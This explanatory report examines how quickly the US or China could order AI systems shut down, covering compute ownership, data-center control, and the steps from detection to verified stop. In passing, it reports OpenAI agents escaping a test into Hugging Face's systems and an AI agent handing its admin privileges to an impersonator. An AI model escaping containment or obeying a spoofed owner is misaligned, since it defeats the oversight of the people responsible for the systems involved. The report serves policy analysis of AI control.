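# Could China or the United States order AI systems shut down, and how fast?

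## What a government would have to stop, and the steps involved

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop or restrict an AI model, the computation that produces it, or the data center where that computation runs. A government might want to issue one if a model were helping someone attack a power grid, for example, or if an AI system were acting in ways its developer could not control. The question arises above all for the United States and China, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes as the primary actors in AI development. In the United States, a few private companies own most of the computing power, while China has a state-coordinated computing network with large state-owned parts. How fast either government could stop an AI system depends partly on that difference and partly on technical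 facts that are the same everywhere.

### Training, inference and copies

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that AI work requires) can run the model.

A training run produces the weights. Thousands of specialized chips process text and other data, measure how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for days to months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the run works as one continuous computation. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's state. If a power failure or a government stops the run, anyone who still has the last checkpoint and can find enough chips can resume from there, losing only the work done since.

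Running a model to answer requests or carry out tasks is called inference, and it needs far less hardware than training. Barnett estimates that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, but only a few to run. That is the minimum for one copy, and a company that serves millions of people runs many copies at once, usually in several data centers. The weights are also easy to move. Those of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up around one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

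Much of the recent concern is about agents, AI systems that use software tools to act as well as write. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request. A separate, conventional program that holds the email account sends the email. Whoever controls that program can halt the agent by revoking its password or closing its connection, whatever the model produces next.

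### Owner, operator, tenant, developer

The people who can physically stop a model may not work for the company that developed it. A data center's owner holds title to the building and perhaps the machines. Its operator employs the staff who control the machines. It may also have tenants, who rent space or computing time. The model's developer may be any of these or none.

At Meta, the AI developer and the computing provider are largely the same company, because Meta mainly supplies computing to itself. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). These three partners are hyperscalers, companies that own and operate very large data centers and rent out computing. The paper proposed that regulators use such providers as intermediaries, because a provider can cut off a customer's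 computing. It judged that providers could probably tell a large training run from large-scale inference using the billing records and basic technical data they already collect, but could not tell what the model was learning from without access to the customer's code and data. The paper analyzed what providers could do but did not test it.

A lawful order can therefore go to a party that cannot carry it out. A landlord who leases a building to an operator may be unable to log in to any of the machines inside. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies others have downloaded. For agents, Perez concludes that the developer, the company that deploys the system and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of the system.

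### What the order could target

The narrowest target is a single model. A model may run on its developer's own service and on other companies' cloud platforms, so an order to shut it down has to reach all of them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems once they are in use, reports that Google's platform has procedures for withdrawing access to certain Anthropic models. An order against one model leaves the data centers free to do other work.

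A single training run is easier to target because it usually occupies a known block of chips under one developer's control. But a model in training has no public users to complain about it, so officials are less likely to notice the run and depend on the developer or the operator to tell them it exists.

An order to shut down one data center stops everything running there, including other tenants' services, some of which people may need in an emergency. The model that prompted the order may still be running in another building.

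The broadest target is all advanced AI computing in a country. Officials would first have to define "advanced" and then locate the machines, because any they missed would keep running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats knowing where chips are as a precondition for inspecting them or shutting them down. Barnett adds that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are currently in relatively few large data centers, which reduces the number of sites officials would have to find.

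### Ways to stop it, and who must act

| Way to stop | Who must act | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking users' access | The developer, and each cloud platform that offers the model | Requests from customers | Training runs, the developer's internal use, copies in other hands |
| Ending the computing jobs | The tenant's engineers, or the operator if it keeps control of the machines | The chosen training run, or the chosen model on those machines | Other jobs; saved weights and checkpoints survive |
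| Disconnecting the network | The operator's network staff, or the telecom companies that supply the lines | Traffic in and out, including anything an agent does elsewhere through that connection | Work that needs nothing from outside the building |
| Cutting the power | The operator, or the electricity supplier if the site has no working backup | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings |

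A company can block access to different degrees. *Beyond Training* lists limiting the rate of requests, suspending a customer, retiring a version of a model and, at the extreme, closing the whole platform. The survey rates these measures as usable now against a misbehaving user if the platform cooperates, but as weaker against someone who retrains the model for harmful ends, and inadequate against that person at high levels of capability. Companies normally retire a version on a published timetable, with notice to customers, so retiring one in an emergency would mean departing from routine procedure.

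Ending the computing jobs is the most direct way to stop a training run. Disconnecting the building from the internet might not affect the run if its data is already inside, but cutting the links between the chips would stop it. Cutting the power is crude and also stops any useful work the chips were doing, but an outsider can check it more easily than the alternatives. Barnett describes powering off or physically disconnecting chips, with inspectors present, as a last resort for states that do not trust subtler monitoring.

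Stopping suddenly can also cause harm. Perez compares agents to a chemical plant, where operators must shut equipment down in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the accident they are trying to prevent. An agent stopped halfway through a job leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent to other systems, and someone has to close these one by one.

### From emergency to confirmed stop

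Total delay is the time from the start of an emergency to confirmation that the targeted computing has stopped. The six steps are detection, decision, legal order, delivery to the operator, execution and verification. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July and still pending, sets out several of these steps. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut their systems down. Anadolu Agency reported that the company would carry out the order and that officials would get no direct access to its servers.

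Detection means noticing the harm and tracing it to a particular model or facility, and the tracing can take much longer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face spotted and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. By Perez's account, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Attribution was also a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Under the script, they learned the source about one game week after the first turn. The designers chose that interval, so it doesn't measure how long attribution would take, but it shows how much officials may have to decide before they know what they are dealing with.

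In the decision step, officials choose to act and select a target. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would first determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a qualifying incident had occurred. Officials then issue a legal order that has a legal basis, names a recipient and specifies an action. If no existing power clearly covers the case, lawyers have to find one that can be interpreted broadly enough to cover it, or officials have to ask for voluntary help.

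The order is delivered once it reaches someone with both the authority and the passwords to carry it out. That person will want to know that the order is genuine, because saboteurs could use fake orders to shut down the systems of any operator that didn't check. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

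Execution is the technical act of stopping the target. When the target spans several sites, this step ends only when the last site has stopped, so the least prepared operator determines how long it takes.

The last step is verification. Under the US House of Representatives bill, the company first confirms that it has complied, and the government then checks through an audit, technical records or an on-site inspection. Officials can verify that certain machines have stopped, but not yet that every copy of a model is gone, a problem Barnett calls unsolved, partly because ordinary training already scatters copies across many chips and checkpoints. The bill does not call for that second check and would require the company to preserve the weights, so the model could run again.

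If the steps follow one another, the total delay is their sum, and the longest step contributes the most. Suppose that tracing the source takes four days, ending the jobs takes ten minutes (an invented figure), and the other steps are instantaneous. Halving the tracing time would save two days, while halving the time to end the jobs would save five minutes, less than a tenth of one percent of the total. In practice, steps can overlap or happen in a different order. Hugging Face cut off the intrusion before anyone had identified its source, which limited the damage but left the system behind it unidentified.

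A fast shutdown also requires every step to be possible. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded independently, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly legal authority for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes, fraud or vehicles, so the percentage is weak evidence about a national emergency, but the split is a reason not to assume that the obstacle will always be the same.

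### Three expectations

People most often expect China to be faster, because the state owns and directs more of what it would have to stop. Under East Data West Computing, a program launched in 2022, the government steers data-center construction to designated hubs. An official who can instruct a state-owned operator through its own chain of command should need less time to produce a legal order and deliver it to the right person, and has less reason to worry that the operator will challenge it in court. If an operator hesitated, the state could also use its control of telecom lines and electricity to cut off the data center.

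Others would argue that the number of companies matters more than who owns them. On this view, the United States can be as fast as China because a few firms control most frontier computing. Officials would need to call only a few people, whose engineers know the systems and already use the controls a shutdown requires. A firm that fears lawsuits or public anger might act before any order arrives. Supporters can also cite June 2026, when Anthropic took two models offline for all users after the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, which forbids supplying a named technology to foreigners without a license.

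Either country might act quickly and still fail to achieve a complete shutdown, because copies of models and the machines that run them may be too dispersed for any national order to reach them all. Someone could take a model's weights out of the country on a hard drive before an order arrives, and published models are already on computers that no official has listed. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI system confined to data centers would be relatively straightforward technically, but they are unsure whether one that has spread widely across personal computers could be shut down at all.

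## Ownership records: who controls computing in China

The expectation that China would be faster depends on how much of its AI computing the state owns, and on whether an owner can switch the machines off. Chinese officials often publish figures on how much computing the country has and where it is, but they publish far less about who owns it. Most of what outsiders know about ownership therefore comes from company announcements, local government notices and the press.

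### The program and its hubs

East Data West Computing began as a decision about where to build data centers. On February 17, 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, and three other central bodies approved eight national computing hubs and ten data-center clusters, as Wang reported in *Green Light for Mega Project to Ramp Up Computing Capacity* (2022). China Daily's *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022) identifies the other three as the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry and the National Energy Administration.

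A hub is a region, and a cluster is a smaller district inside it where the government wants companies to build data centers. Four hubs cover rich or populous city regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which are poorer and mostly farther from the big cities.

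The aims were economic. Most customers are in the east, while the inland provinces have land, cool weather and plenty of wind and solar power. According to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022), the purpose was to raise total computing power and use resources more efficiently. AFP reported in The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* that data centers could also absorb surplus renewable electricity and bring business to neglected rural areas.

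Since then the government has made the program part of a larger plan for a national integrated computing network, which would link data centers across the country for customers to use on demand. Central guidelines issued in October 2026 list the network as a priority, as Xinhua reported in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). In *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), Guo Mingjun, an official at the NDRC's State Information Center, told People's Daily that the network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030.

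Companies, banks and local governments learned from the approvals where construction had official support, and they then built their own sites. The approvals did not make the state the owner of every building in a hub. A planning official may be able to decide where a new data center goes without having any access to the machines in existing ones.

### How much of it is AI computing

General-purpose computing runs websites, databases and office software on ordinary processors. AI computing, which Chinese statistics call intelligent computing, runs on GPUs and similar chips, and matters most for a shutdown order. It is usually measured in EFLOPS, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. China had 788 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). A year later it had 2,185, Economic Information Daily reported in *全国一体化算力监测落地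 算力网建设提速* (2026).

By the end of September 2026, the total was 2,592 EFLOPS, and 52 centers each had more than 10,000 AI chips. The deputy head of a Chinese industry research center gave these figures in a conference speech, which 24 Chasa covered in *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The number of large centers may be more useful here than the total. Barnett's low estimate for training a frontier model is 10,000 chips, so officials looking for the biggest training runs could start with those 52 centers.

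They could not stop there, because developers may be able to combine smaller sites. Liu Yunjie, a leading Chinese network scientist, has cited tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart was 98 percent as efficient as training at a single site. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from an article in which Liu argues for building such a network, relayed by Ginger River Review in *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

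The mix of general-purpose and AI computing varies by location. In Inner Mongolia, AI computing made up 297 of 315 EFLOPS in May 2026, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. Tao found in late 2025 that many other western sites still concentrated on storage and general-purpose work. Counts of buildings or racks don't show this difference. China has 13.73 million standard racks, according to a National Data Administration report cited in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and these could hold either kind of machine.

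Figures on actual use are older and more scattered. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick of the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a state newspaper's report on one western city's AI center, where less than half the rack space was in use and the installed servers ran at under 30 percent of capacity. People involved in the new networks report much better figures. In Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026), an executive at the supercomputer maker Sugon said that coordination between centers had raised one network's utilization from under 50 percent to full. Huanqiu reported an average gain of 40 percent among centers that had joined the national supercomputing internet, which links such centers.

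The utilization rate of under 5 percent that Che cited in *Tech war* does not apply here because it covered ordinary processors in privately held servers. China probably has both a shortage of computing and idle machines. The rating agency Dagong described both in June 2026 and attributed them partly to a mismatch between where the machines are and where customers want them.

### Did the computing move west?

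Irene and Nick argue that the program's slogan is misleading about where China builds computing capacity. They cite a 2025 ranking of provinces by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, with Shanghai, Zhejiang and Beijing close behind. By their account, most new capacity goes to the outskirts of rich eastern cities, and less goes to the remote west.

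Their explanation is partly financial. The NDRC had justified the program by saying that electricity could make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. Irene and Nick reply that operating costs are the wrong measure, because chips and construction cost far more. They cite an estimate that electricity accounts for only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility, which makes cheap power a weak reason to move far from customers and skilled staff.

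Official figures do not necessarily contradict them. In July 2026, the eight hubs and three newer zones for coordinating computing with electricity held more than 85 percent of AI capacity, according to National Data Administration figures in The Independent News' *China’s next stage of modernisation is beyond infrastructure*. The hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so a data center in Langfang, a Hebei city next to Beijing, would raise that percentage without any capacity moving west. Xinhua counts 36 data centers in Langfang.

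Inner Mongolia is harder to fit into Irene and Nick's argument. It had about one-seventh of national AI capacity in May 2026, which is a lot for a region they describe as having received part of "a handful of data centers". A map in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, by Ma (2026) of the research center Carnegie China, also shows the largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. The ranking Irene and Nick use orders the provinces but doesn't show the size of the gaps between them, so Inner Mongolia's fifth place could still mean a large share.

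They are right that the slogan misleads about the east, and they probably understate the west. Closing a few remote parks would not stop most of China's AI computing. Officials would also have to reach sites around the largest cities, where private companies have many of their customers.

### Who owns the sites, and who runs them

The clearest cases of state control are the three state-owned telecom operators, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022), from China Telecom's cloud business, Tianyi Cloud, describes a layout that covers all eight hubs. The layout puts backup and offline analysis in large parks in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, keeps time-sensitive services in the four hubs around big cities, and includes further sites in every province. At such sites the same company can own the building, employ the staff and sell the computing. China Mobile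 has large AI sites too. Che reported in 2024 that its new center in the northeastern city of Harbin ran on 18,000 Chinese-made GPUs.

Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* lists who is building in several of the clusters. In Zhongwei, Ningxia, most announced projects belong to the three telecom companies. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, state-owned banks, Huawei and the cloud company UCloud have joined the telecoms. Ulanqab, in the same region, has attracted more private money, with sites for Apple, Huawei and the video company Kuaishou. Zhangjiakou, northwest of Beijing, has had an Alibaba data center since 2016 and has a Tencent one nearby. China Mobile and China Unicom were also building there. The list draws on corporate announcements and news reports up to 2024 and includes planned sites, so it shows who intended to build but not how many AI chips each company has.

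Huawei is in its own category. It makes AI chips, sells cloud services and runs data centers, and says that its employees own it. According to *开启数字经济新版图,贵州打造“东数西算”数据底座* (Lin, 2022), its largest data center is in Gui'an, Guizhou, and has room for a million servers. Tencent and the state telecoms also have data centers there. A single cluster can therefore contain data centers with different owners, staff and control systems, even where the local government planned the whole district.

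Local governments have their own computing centers, often through companies they own, and it is easy to confuse a center's owner with its operator. The coal city of Jixi, for instance, agreed with a construction company on a 14 billion yuan data center whose suppliers were to include Tencent Cloud, the chip company Enflame and Sugon. A city that buys a center this way may depend on a supplier's engineers to run it. Officials recognize the distinction in at least one setting. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), which invited companies to build exchange points for computing, required applicants to name the builder and the operator separately.

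Private firms also use each other's buildings. Chindata, a data-center company with sites in Zhangjiakou and Shanxi, earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It has also signed a ten-year cooperation agreement with a Zhangjiakou city investment company. Chindata's Zhangjiakou business could look like private infrastructure or part of a municipal plan, depending on which record a researcher reads.

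No reliable breakdown of China's AI computing by owner appears to be public. Producing one would require counting AI chips, adjusting for their performance, and recording owner and operator separately. The number of projects is a poor substitute because a half-empty city computing center counts as much as a cluster of 50,000 chips. Announced investment is little better because it includes buildings that companies never finish. The state telecoms are probably among the largest owners, and Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance also appear to own or rent large sites. Any estimate of each group's percentage share would be a guess.

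### Do private firms depend on the state's machines?

Ma gives a reason to think state control may extend further than the data centers' listed owners suggest. Goldman Sachs estimates that the top American hyperscalers spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese firms. Ma writes that one reason for the gap "may be" that Chinese technology companies rely as much on state-backed data centers as on their own. If so, a private company's model could often be running on machines that a state-owned operator controls.

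Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, which was below its own target. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the main reason was a shortage of GPUs, which Tencent wanted to buy but for a long time could not. The company then spent 31.94 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, two-fifths of the previous year's total. Yang (2026) reported these figures in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好*, an interview with the head of Tencent's cloud business, who also said that the company had never quite had enough computing.

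That accounts for some of the low spending without assuming any reliance on the state. Ma's suggestion is also open to question because government-backed centers stood idle during part of the period when private firms were short of chips. Che's sources said many of the idle centers were too small or too far from major cities. Local governments often required them to use Chinese chips, which worked only with certain models. A company that needed Nvidia chips for training could not simply move its work to one of these centers.

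Renting buildings would not explain the gap well either. A firm that leases a hall from a state telecom and installs its own chips still has to pay for the chips, which are among the largest costs. Ma's suggestion fits better if firms rent complete, working machines from the state, but nobody has shown how much they do this. Tencent is only one company, and others may rely heavily on the state, but its figures are a reason not to assume that private AI work is state-controlled.

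### What the scheduling platforms can do

The platforms in China's national computing network mostly keep records and help customers find machines, according to official notices and press reports. Chinese officials often compare the network to a power grid, with data centers in place of power stations. That comparison suggests more central control than these sources describe, because a grid dispatcher can tell a power station to reduce its output.

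One is a national trial platform for monitoring and scheduling computing. People's Daily reported that by September 2026 it was monitoring over 60 percent of the country's computing, and more than 20 organizations that dispatch computing had joined it. But at the end of 2025 the platform could schedule only 110 EFLOPS, according to Global Times' account of the National Data Administration report, which put the country's AI capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS. Even if all 110 EFLOPS were AI computing, that was only about 7 percent of the country's AI capacity.

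The industry ministry relies on another system, the China Computing Platform. The platform monitors capacity and has a "computing supermarket" with more than 2,000 products and over 10,000 registered business users, according to Economic Information Daily. To connect providers under common rules, the ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for linking computing resources, calls for standard identifiers and for scheduling between different companies and regions. The plan is market-led and covers "public" computing, so it may not apply to a cluster that a developer reserves for its own training.

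Under the Shanghai Data Bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), suppliers that want to join a platform apply, report the type and amount of computing they have, and promise to provide a stable service. Users can then rent computing or call models through the platform. City officials would have a useful list of suppliers and a contact at each one, but they would not learn from these records which model a customer was training.

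No public document appears to give any of these platforms the power to end a job that a tenant is already running. The Chinese word for scheduling, *diaodu*, can cover anything from matching a buyer with a seller to sending a job to a particular machine. Software that places a job can normally cancel it, so some platforms may be able to withdraw work they sent to a member center, but a platform that only introduces a customer to a supplier never handles the job. Officials could order a platform to stop sending new work to a center, but a training run already under way would continue.

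An operator's own system is different, because the operator controls the machines. China Mobile uses what it calls a computing-network "brain" to coordinate computing, network traffic and electricity, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). People's Daily described staff at a data center near Zhangjiakou raising the computing load when wind and solar power are plentiful and using batteries to help adjust the load when the power supply fluctuates. Operators can therefore already change how much work their machines do. These controls are on site or within one company, and connecting a center to a national platform does not by itself give Beijing control of them.

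Some developers may prefer to keep it that way. In the same newspaper pages as Yang's interview, Fang Lei of the computing supplier Jiuzhang said that AI companies could buy capacity from several suppliers and use it together over fast connections. Fang thought the customer should coordinate this, since it cares most about the cost. Each operator in such a training run would see only its own part.

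### Rival provinces and idle centers

Central officials do not yet have a complete list of the computing they would be trying to stop. In January 2026 the industry ministry called for automated monitoring of all 31 mainland provinces and major computing companies by the end of the year, along with better checks on data quality, as Wang and Sun (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*. In September, a government-backed conference announced that the China Computing Platform had achieved unified national monitoring, but Economic Information Daily's report on the announcement still listed scattered sites and an unclear inventory among the problems. The government evidently considered the work unfinished, because in November a new government roadmap called for a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing, according to Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing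 networks*.

Competition among local governments for data centers adds to the difficulty. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for AI and computing, including vouchers that help customers pay for computing, according to Lian (2026). Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province outside the eight national hubs, subsidizes computing and electricity and has a 2 billion yuan industrial fund, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). Tao counted more than 30 cities developing AI computing centers by late 2025.

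Cities and provinces also build their own scheduling systems. Chongqing aims to have 100 EFLOPS of schedulable AI computing by 2027, nearly as much as the national trial platform could schedule at the end of 2025. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) describes a partnership that would place some of this capacity in Xinjiang, more than a thousand kilometers away. Officials who needed to stop a job on those machines might have to deal with both the government that arranged the work and the government where the machines are located.

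CAICT, in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), describes the result as separate networks, some organized by industry and others by region. It says users still have trouble finding computing, moving work to it and using it well. The same problems would make an emergency order harder to carry out, because officials who cannot find spare capacity for a customer may also miss capacity that someone is using without their knowledge.

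Idle centers make the records less trustworthy, because a city that borrowed money to build one has a reason to exaggerate how busy it is. They could also make a shutdown less effective. If officials halted a training run in one province, a developer with a checkpoint could look for unused chips in another to continue it, provided the chips were suitable and powerful enough. Concern about overbuilding has reached the top of the government. Ginger River Review reported that Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion and excessive competition in computing when he visited Ulanqab in October 2026.

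Rivalry between local governments looks like a bigger obstacle to finding the right machines than to getting local officials to obey an emergency order. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that authority over AI is still more centralized in China than in the United States, even though Chinese local governments do much to carry out and experiment with policy. A mayor who competes for data centers also depends on superiors for promotion, and might stop too much computing rather than risk stopping too little.

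### From the owner to the machines

People expect central ownership to mean a short chain of command. That is most plausible where a state telecom owns the building, employs the staff and sells the computing. Even there, the company might need to work out which customer's job to end.

If ByteDance's work ran in a Chindata building, Chinese officials would be in a position much closer to that of American officials. Chindata's staff could cut the power to the hall. If ByteDance kept control of the servers, its own engineers would be needed to end one job and leave the others running. If neither company responded, the state could fall back on its control of telecom lines and electricity. Whether a particular official could lawfully order that depends on China's emergency and internet laws, not on who owns the building or the servers.

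A half-empty municipal center could also be slow to shut down because it lacks skilled staff. Irene and Nick cite a report in an industry ministry newspaper that China is short of skilled computing workers, including people to operate and manage the centers. A city that owns all its machines may still have to call a supplier to find someone who can shut down a job safely.

Ownership records don't show what a data center is running at a given moment, who holds the administrator passwords, or whether the developer has another copy of the AI system elsewhere, perhaps on computing it rents abroad. They also don't show how quickly a shutdown order would be carried out. A manager at a state company might act on the first call from Beijing or wait for written confirmation from two levels of superiors. Only a timed drill or a real order could show which is more common.

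## Ownership records: who controls computing in the United States

AI chip ownership is easier to trace in the United States than in China. Most of the big owners are listed companies that report their spending to investors, and Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, reports its sales. There is no official register of owners, so ownership figures are still estimates. Some of the most detailed, for the end of 2025, come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI.

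### Who owns the chips

The estimates are in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and a chip that can do twice as many simple calculations per second counts as two H100s. By this measure, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
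|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.8 million | 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| All Chinese companies together | about 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% |

The shares assume a world total of 20 million, and the last row is the remainder. CoreWeave is the largest of the specialist cloud firms, which mainly rent out AI chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX, develops the Grok models. The Chinese row excludes chips smuggled in despite US export controls.

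Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that, for the five largest owners, the researchers converted Nvidia's revenue into numbers of chips and divided the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. The split among buyers came from outside analysts such as Omdia, which estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's main AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. The researchers compared the results with each company's capital spending and added the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google's own designs make up about three-quarters of its total.

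CoreWeave's chip count was estimated differently, from the 850 megawatts that the company told investors its data centers could draw at the end of 2025. That number of chips should have earned $4.93 billion for the year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The xAI figure comes from the capacity of its two data centers in the Memphis area.

The researchers corrected their estimates after finding in April 2026 that they had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). The figures also include chips that companies had bought but not yet installed. Probably only about 70 percent of Google's chips were running at the end of the year.

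These percentages are shares of the world total, and some of the chips are abroad. Because the world total includes Chinese and other foreign owners, the five companies own more than 71 percent of American-owned AI computing. Their share would be about 75 percent if every owner in the table's last row were American, and about 91 percent if none were. The true share is somewhere between, since that row includes both American and foreign cloud companies.

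Ordinary computing is much less concentrated. Hyperscalers had 44 percent of the world's data-center capacity of all kinds in early 2025, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by CIO Dive. Another 34 percent was on businesses' own premises. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* forecasts that hyperscalers will have 67 percent by 2031, so this difference in concentration may narrow.

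### Where the developers' models run

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models officials might most want to stop, own very little of this hardware. The usage estimates below, with 90 percent ranges, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3 to 2.2) | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; also deals with Google and Amazon |
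| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7) | Amazon and Google; CoreWeave and SpaceX added in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million (0.6 to 1.6) | Meta; also deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius |
| xAI | 0.6 million (0.55 to 0.7) | Its own |

Some of these figures are better supported than others. OpenAI disclosed its own electrical capacity, but the estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. The figure for Google DeepMind depends on how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports "significant guesswork" about that division. All five figures are nearly a year old. OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the current numbers are probably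 much larger.

The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, out of probably 12 to 16 million running worldwide, depending on how long buyers took to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five had less than half of the total. An order that stopped all their work would therefore leave a lot of AI computing running, including smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

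Much of the leading developers' computing is at a few very large sites. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Amazon-designed chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic is probably its only or main user. Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had reached about 510,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of the older Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

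The ownership figures don't show which of these sites was training a model on a given day and which was serving customers. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. A single training run can also use a small part of a company's computing. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024. Late that year it built a cluster of 100,000 for its next models, and even that cluster was only about 15 percent of its AI computing. Officials who wanted to stop one run would therefore have to ask which building it was in.

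### How many companies one order must reach

To stop every running copy of one Anthropic model, officials would presumably call Anthropic first, but other companies own the machines. Converge Digest lists six infrastructure suppliers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, SpaceX and Fluidstack, a smaller cloud firm. With Anthropic, that makes seven companies. SpaceX supplies the Memphis data centers, for which Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Peddie's *Anthropic is the supershopper for AI processors*. SpaceX also owns xAI, so part of an order against Anthropic would go to a competitor.

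Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing and also sell its models to their own cloud customers, so a shutdown would have to cover three more services but no additional companies. These sales brought in perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the revenue from running Anthropic's models in 2025 and used about 10 percent of its computing. Epoch AI warns that a developer may have no operational control over machines that serve its models on another company's platform. Businesses that build the models into their own products would need no separate order, because they lose access once the hosts stop serving the models.

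Landlords are the hardest to count. According to the Synergy figures, just over half of hyperscalers' capacity is in buildings they own, so a little under half may be in buildings owned by others. Those figures cover all their data centers, and the share for AI sites could differ. If each supplier except SpaceX rented one building for Anthropic's work, each from a different landlord, the total would rise from seven companies to twelve. The real number could be higher or lower, because a large cloud company may have several landlords or may use only its own buildings for Anthropic.

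Investors further complicate ownership. xAI and outside investors jointly own Colossus 2, and Converge Digest lists the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone among those financing Anthropic's infrastructure. Such firms may have a legal claim on the equipment, but they are unlikely to have staff operating it, so officials seeking a fast shutdown would have little reason to call them.

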